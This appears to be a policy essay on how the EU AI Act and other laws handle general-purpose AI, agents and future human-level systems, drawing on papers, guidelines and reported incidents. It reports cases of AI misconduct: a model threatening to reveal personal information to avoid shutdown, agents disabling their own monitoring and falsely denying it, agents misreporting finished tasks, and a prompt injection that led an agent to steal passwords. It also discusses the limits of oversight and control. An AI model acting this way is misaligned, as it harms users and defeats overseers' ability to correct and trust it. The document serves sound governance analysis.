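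5. *Risk that begins at release.* Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system on the market or into service. A firm can try out faulty versions of a hiring program on old applications without costing anyone a job.

6. *Time to learn from accidents.* Providers must monitor their systems after sale and correct faults, and the Act defines a "serious incident" as one that has already led to harm, such as a death or damage to property. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year. If a hiring program turns out to reject women unfairly, its provider can repair it and lawmakers can tighten the rules before the next one goes on sale.

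The last four assumptions follow fairly naturally from the first two. Something with one purpose, whose output has no effect until a person acts on it, can do little harm before its release. Any harm it does will usually affect only a few people at a time, and can be traced to whoever made or used it.

Even ordinary software does not always fit these assumptions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper produced with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates how risky an operation will be, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be afterwards. If the first vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate, the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm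 system. Neither system would have undergone a substantial modification, so the Act would not require a new assessment of either.

### Why lawmakers had tools in mind

The European Commission's treatment of AI as a tool was partly a choice. In April 2018, the Commission defined AI as systems that take actions "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve goals. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it instead defined AI as software that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives".

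Boine and Rolnick attribute the change largely to the scandals of the time. One concerned COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Another concerned Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook data to target political messages. Both relied on fairly simple statistics. A COMPAS score also had no effect until a judge or probation officer used it, so rules about biased data and officials who trusted scores too much were a sensible response.

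*Governing AI*, a paper from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, argued openly for this focus. It told policymakers to concentrate on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular, well-defined problems, instead of making policy for artificial general intelligence. It argued that machine learning is a form of statistical inference that depends on context, and that AI systems were still less sensitive to context than a toddler or a pet. It therefore concluded that governing AI was, "at least for now", a matter of managing the people who build and use it. It named biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the distribution of AI's benefits as the main problems.

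This advice was reasonable for the systems it described, and those problems remain. But it relied on the claim that AI could be applied only in well-specified domains. A single model can now prove theorems, update customer records and write software, so that reason for leaving general systems aside no longer holds. The claim was qualified with "at least for now", but a law cannot easily include such a condition. The final Act restored autonomy to the definition of AI, but most of its requirements still depend on a system's intended purpose.

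### Faroldi's argument

The philosopher Federico Faroldi argues in *Risk and artificial general intelligence* (2024) that the Act's approach to risk is inadequate for truly general systems that act as agents. Part of the difficulty is that the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system usually becomes high-risk because of what its provider intends it to do. A fully general system has no particular intended use, so it could avoid those duties however capable or dangerous it was.

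The problem predates the Act. Boine and Rolnick point out that OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its first draft.

One reply is that regulators can assign a purpose to a system whose provider has not chosen one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do this when a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The system's intended purpose then includes those uses, which makes the system high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind a court, but they show that a company may not be able to escape the rules by refusing to name a purpose.

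A provider can still exclude high-risk uses clearly in all its materials. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already trying to reduce their obligations by excluding such uses in their policies. A customer who then builds a recruiting tool on the system becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) goes further and says that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, not the company that supplies it. That is hard to reconcile with the draft guidelines or with Article 3, which refers to the use intended by the provider.

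If "reach" means only that somebody has a legal duty, Faroldi's argument is too strong. It is more persuasive about what that duty would involve. A provider whose chat assistant counts as intended for every high-risk use would have to show that it is accurate enough to mark exams, assess asylum claims and rank job applicants. Each of those uses needs its own standard of success, and no list of standards covers a system that can do anything. An agent might also start doing high-risk work that neither the provider nor the customer had planned, and then nobody would have made the deliberate choice of purpose on which the law could base a duty.

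### The rules for general-purpose models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, EU lawmakers recognised the gap and, late in the negotiations, added separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the product built around the model. The new rules apply to models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

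Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as one addition or multiplication. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in about 29 days:

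10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 10,000) = 2.5 million seconds

A provider whose model passes the threshold can try to show that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. This flexibility is useful because the amount of computation is only a rough guide to ability. A better training method could produce an equally capable model with far fewer operations.

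The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains in detail how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Code requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must test how a model behaves with software tools and as part of an agent, as well as how it answers single questions. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

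These rules abandon some tool assumptions and keep others:

| Tool assumption | General-purpose model rules |
|---|---|
| Fixed purpose | Dropped: duties depend on generality, capability and computation |
| Human between output and effect | Mostly dropped: providers must consider loss of control and test models as agents |
| Stable behaviour after release | Mostly dropped: providers must keep assessing risk throughout a model's life |
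| Identifiable responsible people | Kept: the duties fall on the model's provider |
| Risk that begins at release | Partly kept: assessment starts during development, but coverage of models never released is disputed |
| Time to learn from accidents | Partly kept: providers must estimate harm in advance and allow a safety margin, but they also learn from incident reports |

The dispute over unreleased models matters because AI companies often use their most capable models internally first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers much of this internal use. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Providers can put a system into service by using it themselves.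 Article 2(6) exempts AI made and used only for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this narrowly, distinguishing scientific research from research aimed at products.

There is also a good case against this reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The recital that Pistillo relies on also exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model helping to design its successor meets that description. Pistillo accepts that it remains an open question whether the Act covers a system that does dangerous things before anyone outside the company can use it.

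### Medical devices in the United States

American law regulated medical devices by their intended use long before modern AI. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intent from evidence such as labels and advertisements. Makers commonly get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which requires both to have the same intended use.

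Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA review as long as a human still makes the decision. The doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation and must not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt, so a program that suggests a drug from a patient's notes might avoid review, while one that looks for tumours on a scan would not.

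Whether software counts as a medical device can depend more on its purpose than on its ability. Suppose a general chat assistant and a specialised app give the same diagnosis from the same description of a rash. The app is probably a medical device because its maker has advertised it for diagnosis, but the assistant may not be if its maker never intended it for medical use. This distinction makes sense while general systems are clearly worse than specialised ones, since few people would rely on them for diagnosis. It makes less sense once the general system is as good and more people use it.

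### Four borderline cases

A program that marks possible tumours for a radiologist is close to a pure tool. Its maker chooses the task, doctors can compare its results with later biopsies, and a person decides what to do about each scan. The same program is less like a tool if the hospital lets it clear healthy-looking scans that no doctor will read, because its mistakes would then affect patients directly.

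A driverless car has a fixed purpose, taking passengers where they want to go, but nobody approves each turn or use of the brakes. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, report that the US Department of Transportation accepted that Alphabet's autonomous cars could legally count as drivers. Regulators can still cope reasonably well without a human between output and effect, because they can test the car on a defined task, hold its manufacturer responsible and order a recall after a series of crashes. A law can therefore remain useful when one tool assumption fails, if the others hold.

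A chat assistant has no fixed purpose, but a person usually reads its answer before acting on it. CERRE considers a company that gives all its employees such an assistant. Staff in the hiring department still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this makes the assistant part of a high-risk hiring system. If it does, many ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk AI. If not, the assistant could influence who gets an interview without the checks that apply to a specialised hiring program.

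A coding agent is furthest from being a tool. If a user asks it to make a website faster, it decides which files to change, runs commands and tests the result. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the steps, and some of them take effect before anyone sees them. How far it departs from a tool depends on its permissions. If a programmer must approve every change before it reaches the live website, a human still reviews the agent's output before it has most of its effects. An agent using the same model could be allowed to publish its own changes, which would remove that safeguard.

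How far a law treats AI as a tool is therefore a matter of degree, as is how far a machine is a tool, and it can vary within a single law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act. One change made the Act rely more on a fixed purpose, because an AI system now performs a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. Another change banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed to do this, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The rule on safety functions would be hard to apply to a system with no fixed purpose, whereas the ban would work much as it does now.

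## How AI agents strain existing rules

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine at its office and told it to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and once offered to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Improved models later did much better at the same office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters they lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

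In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues use the vending machine to show how an agent can fail without any single output being the cause. The machine's losses built up over weeks of decisions that nobody checked individually. The paper argues that the EU's AI Act applies to agents like this but suits them poorly. The Act relies on a system's risks staying much the same after release, but an agent's risks depend on the tools it can use and the permissions its user grants, both of which the user can change quickly.

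### Agents and the high-risk class

Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but the demanding duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and that classification depends largely on intended use. A company could sell an agent for office work, and a customer could use it to sort job applications. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether authorities may go beyond the provider's description and consider how customers actually use the agent.

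Even under the Commission's draft guidelines, an agent would not be classed as high-risk if its provider had firmly excluded high-risk uses. The class would also leave out agents that do consequential work outside the listed areas, such as a personal assistant that can read someone's email and book their travel.

Many uses of AI are hard to classify. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts examined 106 uses and could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. Agents raise new questions. If a company uses an agent to train staff on the job, it is unclear whether this counts as vocational training, which is on the high-risk list. A legal agent that reads leases may be low-risk until a lease ends up in court, when the same work starts to resemble weighing evidence for a judge. In most cases the provider answers such questions itself, since the Act does not require a regulator's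 approval before sale.

### What the duties demand of an agent

The Act is strictest for high-risk agents that run on models with systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues focus on these agents and still find problems with performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

**Performance.** The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy requires a right answer, which exists for a program that spots tumours but not for an agent that shares out scarce housing support between families. Testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same weakness. Robustness fits agents better because it concerns whether behaviour holds up as conditions change. But the Act's examples are backups and fail-safes, which help when a part breaks. Agents can also cause harm when nothing has broken, as when pricing algorithms at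 German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense.

An agent can also understand its goal and still pursue it in a way that nobody wanted. In a simulated company, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to internal emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. An accuracy test would not catch this. The rules for providers of the largest models are more promising because they require these companies to consider loss of control and test their models as agents. The companies could give an agent a long, complex task and watch whether its methods change. Even so, such tests may miss some failures. Wall Street Journal staff derailed an AI-run vending machine in ways its designers had not foreseen.

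**Misuse.** Criminals and spies can run their own agents. A group probably sponsored by the Chinese state, for example, used Claude for cyber-espionage. They can also hijack other people's agents. Instructions hidden on a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal its user's passwords and code. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models deals with misuse at length, and also covers the danger that a model will copy itself out of its developer's control. But many of the safeguards it relies on are designed to detect harmful requests or answers, so they could miss a hijacked AI financial adviser that gives sensible answers in every conversation but steers its user towards bad decisions over several months.

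**Privacy.** An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to pass on the patient's medical history but should not mention their bank balance. Ordinary software keeps such information separate because each program can access only some of it. In 2025 a start-up's agent told an outsider about a confidential plan to buy a company, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. EU data protection law requires many organisations to assess the risks before they process personal data, which is difficult if an agent chooses what to collect as it works. The model's provider must keep assessing systemic risks but rarely sees how customers use the agent. Customers can see this, but most of their duties fall due before the agent starts work.

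**Equity.** Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that judge creditworthiness or price certain insurance must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. A private employer that lets an agent run its recruitment has no such duty. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the Act does little to spread the benefits of agents beyond people with money and technical skill. This objection is weaker, since few people would expect a product safety law to distribute productivity gains.

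**Oversight.** The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but this helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent to a stranger. There may also be a gap between the provider's duties and the customer's. The provider must design oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act clearly obliges a customer to put complicated ones into practice. This is debatable, because customers must follow the provider's instructions, which could include the measures. The time that oversight takes is a more stubborn problem, because people buy agents so that they do not have to watch them.

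### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. When one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises both. But if a Spanish company builds a recruitment agent on an American model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model.

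If that agent treats applicants unfairly, the cause might lie in the model, the Spanish company's design, a tool from a third company or the employer's settings. Different parties would hold the evidence about each. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the national authority must act, for example by ordering a recall, whereas after one with a model, the Commission decides whether to step in. Applicants cannot sue under the Act itself, although other EU laws may allow it.

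Both kinds of authority need people who understand agents, and such people are expensive. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, some of which exist to promote AI. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. METR has about 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of agents. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn between $52,000 and $109,000. For similar roles, the UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 and METR pays $200,000 to $340,000.

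### Three lessons for lawmakers

Gardhouse and colleagues mainly argue that lawmakers should stop centring their rules on a discrete product. An agent that can only read a company's accounts is much less dangerous than the same agent with permission to make payments, yet the product is identical. New laws in California and New York avoid part of the problem by placing duties on large developers, whatever their models are for. The weakness of these laws is that a small company can also build or run a very capable agent.

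Responsibility is also spread across too many companies. The Act relies on companies further down the chain to manage risks using information from those further up, which may disclose little. Companies whose tools an agent uses, such as a payment service or a database, mostly fall outside the Act's categories. Contracts can fill some of the gap when everyone knows in advance which tools the agent will use. When several agents interact, no single company can see everything they do. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should start by pooling the information that companies already have to report.

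Regulators who check only from time to time will miss much of what agents do. A report on an agent can be accurate on the day of release and out of date a month later, after customers have connected new tools. Continuous monitoring would be better, but a full record of what an agent does for someone is also a record of that person's private affairs.

### The case that the Act already covers agents

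*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that sell agents in Europe, offers a more favourable reading. The Act never defines an agent. Nannini and colleagues think this was deliberate, and that lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems of any design so that they would not need a new definition each time the technology changed. The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after release and can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that sends emails and changes databases fits every part of that definition.

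On this reading, the rules that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one built the same way to summarise meetings only has to meet transparency rules. A provider should therefore start by listing every action its agent can take, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it might affect.

Nannini and colleagues also propose a practical way to oversee agents by setting limits outside the model. A model may not follow an instruction not to delete files, but an agent with read-only access to those files cannot delete them. Before an irreversible action, the software can wait for a person's approval while the agent continues with work that does not depend on the decision. The overseer then has to understand only one proposed action, such as a payment, which is far easier than following everything the agent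 does.

Changes in behaviour are harder to handle. If an agent picks from a list of tools that its provider tested and documented, the original assessment already covers that choice. If the model keeps learning from its customers, it may need a new assessment. The most difficult case is an agent that gradually changes how it works, for instance by building up a memory or finding new ways to combine its tools, because the provider may be unable to tell whether the agent still behaves like the one it assessed.

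Providers cannot test every possible sequence of an agent's actions in advance. An agent that chooses among k tools at each of n steps can follow up to kⁿ paths. Ten tools and eight steps give 100 million paths, which a computer running a thousand tests a second could finish in 28 hours. Twenty tools and ten steps give about 10 trillion, which would take the same computer more than 300 years. Providers can test a sample, as makers of other products do, but a sample is most likely to miss rare and dangerous combinations.

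Nannini and colleagues conclude that if a provider cannot trace such changes in a high-risk agent, it cannot show that the agent meets the Act's requirements and so may not sell it. They see this as the law working as intended, although the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

| Question | Gardhouse and colleagues | Nannini and colleagues | How far they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Act cover agents? | Yes, in most cases | Yes | Hardly at all |
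| What if nobody can trace how a high-risk agent changes? | The Act is a poor fit, and harm may go unnoticed | The provider may not sell the agent | A real conflict |
| Can people oversee agents? | The Act presupposes control that is hard to achieve | Often, with limits outside the model; groups of agents remain an unsolved problem | Partly |
| Will technical standards help? | They leave companies a great deal of discretion | They are the main route to compliance, but incomplete | Mostly emphasis |
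| Who answers for outside tools? | Largely nobody under the Act | Largely nobody under the Act | Not at all |

The conflict over untraceable agents is partly about what counts as success. A rule that keeps unsafe agents off the market succeeds, even if it also keeps out some useful ones. But providers of high-risk systems mostly assess their own systems, so a provider that overestimates its agent's safety can sell it until an authority notices. How well the rule works therefore depends on the regulators' staff and skills, which are what Gardhouse and colleagues worry about most.

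European standards bodies are drafting standards to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones, but the drafts only partly address the threats to AI agents. Companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Nannini and colleagues expect the drafts to address agents' permissions and human oversight. However, of the five groups of threats in a survey they cite, they find that the drafts deal substantively with only two: hidden instructions and excessive permissions. The drafts largely leave out threats that arise between agents, attacks through the interfaces agents use, and problems of autonomy, such as an agent that satisfies the letter of its goal while defeating the purpose. Most of the drafts were confidential, so Nannini and colleagues had to infer much of their content from the Act.

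The authors don't think better standards would solve everything, either. They describe "structural mismatches" between agents and a method that assumes a product's important properties are fixed when it goes on sale. They dismiss the idea of a system changing its own goals or field of use without human control as science fiction, but their hardest case includes an agent that extends its work beyond the documented uses.

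Other laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. EU cybersecurity law applies to much of the software that companies sell, but it protects systems from attack and does not require an agent to be safe in normal use. General product safety law probably excludes software that is not part of a physical product. European law therefore requires no general safety check before sale for many agents outside the high-risk class. The EU's revised liability law does cover software, so people harmed by a defective agent may be able to claim compensation.

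Nannini and colleagues report one rule that seems to fit agents well. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority advised that no agent should do all of the following without human oversight: process material from untrusted sources, use sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. The rule depends on an agent's permissions and surroundings, much as Gardhouse and colleagues recommend, and it works for an agent with any purpose or none. The idea came from computer security work by Simon Willison and by Meta, and the authority applied it as a test under EU data protection law. That law is older than today's agents, which suggests that a broadly written law can be applied to new technology if a regulator is willing to interpret it.

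### Three incidents in 2026

Ordinary software rules would have dealt with more of the following incidents than one might expect, if they had applied at the right time.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June and that nobody told the government until September. Policy made for AI tools assumes that a person decides whether to act on their output, but this agent's action affected someone else's system without a person choosing that result. A duty to report breaches within days would have prevented the long delay, though not the breach itself, and it works equally well whether the intruder is a person, a simple program or an agent. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who intend to break in, and in a case like this there may be no such person.

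Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's report, says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. These cases contradict the assumption that risk begins at release. A conventional hacking program aimed at the wrong address could have done similar damage, and the usual precaution, a test network with no outside connection, would have prevented it. A law would have to require that precaution during testing, when much product regulation does not yet apply. Relying on the agent to notice the mistake would also be unwise, since Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

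In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The assumption of stable behaviour failed in these cases, because an assessment made under close monitoring is a poor guide to what an agent will do once it has weakened that monitoring. Well-run companies already stop employees from editing the records used to audit their work, and the same restriction on the agents would probably have protected the monitoring.

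Ordinary software can produce a faulty log, but it does not answer an investigator's questions untruthfully, so a false denial by an AI agent is a less familiar problem. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. They conclude that investigators need independent evidence from the systems an agent used, not just a record of what it claims to have done. Few rules for ordinary software would have had a reason to require such evidence.

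### Narrow tools and general models in policing

If general systems are so hard to check, a public body could use simpler ones where possible. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make this argument about the police. They point out that most safety guidance developed around narrow AI, which is built for a single task. To build such a tool, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure mistakes, and this work produces much of the evidence about safety.

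A general model needs none of this preparation, because an officer can give it a new task by typing a sentence. In the comparison below, the narrow tool is a program that scores the risk of reoffending, and the general one is a model that summarises case files.

| What the police need to check | Narrow tool | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare its predictions with what happened | Hard to define: every sentence may be true and the summary may still mislead |
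| Bias | Compare error rates between groups | May lie in wording, such as "aggressive" for one group and "distressed" for another |
| Explanation | Change the inputs and see how the score moves | The model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer |
| Accountability | The tool gives a score and an officer makes the decision | The model does the analysis on which the officer would have based the decision |

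Evidence about narrow tools also builds up over time. If one police force finds that a facial recognition program makes more mistakes with certain faces, other forces can use the finding, because they use such programs for the same task. But a finding about how a general-purpose model summarizes burglary reports may reveal little about how the same model summarizes child protection files. Narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, which has kept their number low enough for auditors to keep up.

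The usual safeguard for a general model is to have an officer check its work. Relins and Birks argue that this is incoherent for many of the tasks police forces have in mind. To find an error in a summary of a long case file, the officer has to read the file to know what a correct summary would contain, so the force saves no time. If the officer only skims the file, the force saves time but loses the check. Fluent writing makes skimming more tempting. Relins and Birks cite a set of experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

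Their dilemma is real but somewhat overstated. Checking is often quicker than writing, especially if each statement in a summary cites a page in the file. An officer cannot so quickly check whether the model has left something out, and an omission could matter more than a wrong date. Evaluators can also judge open-ended work against a clear standard, as Epoch AI's researchers did when they graded models on tasks from their own jobs. That took experts who knew each task well, though, and a police force would have to repeat the exercise for each important use.

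Many official frameworks require close checks only for high-stakes uses, to limit the burden. Relins and Birks think this distinction is hard to make inside a police force. Summarising an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but it becomes high-stakes if a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether a child is at risk. The force's reason for buying the system does not determine how important each output will become.

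They recommend that a force use a narrow tool whenever one would do the job and the force has the data and skills to build it. Otherwise, the force should record why it needs a general model. A force with thousands of correctly labelled emergency calls could train a program to sort new ones, but it could not easily build a narrow tool to summarise every kind of case file. The distinction depends on the underlying model, so a product sold only for writing witness statements still counts as general if it runs on a general model. This closes an easy loophole, but it may be too strict for a product that uses such a model only to pull dates out of a form, where anyone can measure the errors.

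Narrow tools are not always safe. COMPAS was narrow, and ProPublica still found reason to call it biased. But ProPublica could check COMPAS by comparing its scores with later arrests. The same check would be much harder if a police force used a general model to write free-text assessments.

Relins and Birks want to pause the operational use of general models in policing until researchers find reliable ways to test them on particular police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough and could withdraw permission when a developer changed the model. They base the proposal on argument and other researchers' experiments, without a trial in a police force, so it is unclear how many useful applications the pause would delay. The pause would also be difficult to enforce because staff across Britain's public services have already begun using general-purpose AI on their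 own initiative.

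## What human-level systems would change for policy

A hypothetical firm has no employees. Its managers, engineers and salespeople are all AI systems, each better at the job than the person it replaced. The firm trains its own general-purpose model, uses it to make a program that ranks job applicants, and sells the program to employers across Europe. People own the shares, and three human directors can replace the managers or close the firm.

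No such firm exists, so any claim about how existing laws would apply to one is an inference. HLMI would make such a firm possible, though years might pass before anyone founded one.

### Duties that depend on a purpose

The EU's AI Act would suit the firm's product well. The program has a fixed purpose, ranking applicants, which puts it in the high-risk class. The AI engineers would have to test its accuracy, check its data for bias and write its technical documentation. By definition, they would do this better and more cheaply than people, and an inspector could compare the program's rankings with how applicants later performed.

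The workforce is harder to classify because it has no fixed purpose, which is what worried Faroldi. The AI manager runs a software company this year and could move it into shipping next year. A system that hires people is high-risk, but this manager hires nobody, so it might avoid the strictest duties while a modest ranking program has to meet them all. The rules for general-purpose models could still cover the model behind the manager.

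### Supervising work that people cannot evaluate

If the Act's duty of human oversight covered the AI manager, only the three directors could carry it out. They could stop the manager by cutting off its computing power, as long as it did not resist, but overriding its decisions sensibly would be much harder.

Suppose the manager gets 98% of yes-or-no decisions right, a director gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions they would disagree 212 times, and the director would be right in 16 of those cases. A director who always overrode the manager would correct 16 mistakes and make 196 new ones. Directors would soon learn to approve everything. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay from Keep The Future Human that campaigns against building AGI, argues that competition would push them the same way and that the role of a chief executive in this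 position would shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

One of the 16 mistakes could still ruin the firm or harm the public. To find it, the directors would have to evaluate the manager's reasoning, and whether they could do so depends on how far its ability exceeds theirs. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to inspect, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even with full access. Better engineering might fix opacity. COMPAS, the American program for scoring defendants, was only opaque, because its developer kept the method as a trade secret.

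Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Oversight of central banks depends on this similarity. Legislators may not follow a bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation met its target, question the governor and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. But if the gap in ability between overseers and those they oversee were large enough, all the checks would weaken together, because each requires overseers to judge performance for themselves.

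Rost writes about an AI with limited public authority, such as one that monitors a treaty, but the argument seems to apply to the firm too. The directors could read the manager's explanations but not assess them, and they would not know when to replace it. They could still judge it by profits, but a manager that understood the accounts far better than they did could raise this year's profit by taking a risk that would not show for a decade. Human auditors sometimes catch human managers who do this.

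People could still understand the work of machines that only just met the definition of HLMI. A good accountant, for example, could check the books of a machine slightly better than the best accountant. But supervision is also a task, so by definition machines would do it better and more cheaply than people. A firm that kept human supervisors would have higher costs than its rivals unless the law required them to keep human supervisors too.

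The same fact suggests that AI could help the overseers. The directors could use an AI auditor from another company to examine the manager's decisions. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models, and suggests that several systems could check one another. The directors would then need to judge only the auditor, which they could test by planting 100 known faults in the accounts and counting how many it found. This test would work better for accounts and code than for business strategy, where people may not know what a fault looks like. Two auditors built on the same model might also miss the same faults.

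### Constant change and missing employees

The Act requires a provider to reassess a high-risk product after a substantial modification. A firm with AI engineers could repeat the whole assessment every night, which no human-staffed firm could afford, so this part of the Act might work better than it does now.

It is hard to decide which changes are substantial. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily. By March the system may be much more capable, although the company considered each adjustment too small to report. If each day's change improved the system by 1% and the company reported only changes above 5%, it would report nothing for 60 days while the system became 82% better. Comparing each version with the last one assessed, instead of with yesterday's, would solve this problem.

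A firm whose work was done by AI systems would still be liable for what it did. Regulators could fine it and customers could sue it, so its owners would have a financial reason to run it carefully even if they understood little of what it did. Liability would fail if the firm caused more harm than it could pay for. Ordinary companies already pose this problem, and compulsory insurance is a familiar answer.

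The loss of human employees is a newer problem. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage serious risks when they report concerns, and Kwon and Casper think such insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. This firm has no human employees to report violations. A law could require its AI systems to report breaches to the regulator, but whether they did would depend on how the firm had trained them. Laws that depend on what someone knew or intended would also be hard to apply, because the directors might have known nothing about the breach.

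### Work done before release

The firm's most valuable work is designing its next model, which its engineers do with a system the firm never sells. Under a rule that applies only once a system is sold, regulators would examine the ranking program closely but not the system that built it.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before announcing it, and Anthropic did the same with its Mythos Preview for at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Pistillo cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Kwon and Casper add that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access. Some comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs.

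Kwon and Casper compared how three laws and a US Senate bill treated internal use as of January 2026:

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What regulators would learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, but key boundaries are untested | A general account of the developer's safety process, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
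| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | In part: developers must supply code and data on request, but the ban on unapproved systems covers only release to outsiders | Very little, unless regulators already know which company to ask |

The two state laws require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The quarterly reports under these laws contain summaries but not the underlying test results, so a regulator would have to rely on the firm's own assurance about its engineers' safety. Nuclear regulation is much more demanding, with government inspectors working at the plants.

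In Europe, much depends on the scope of the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but the firm's engineers would not be, because their research is meant to produce something to sell.

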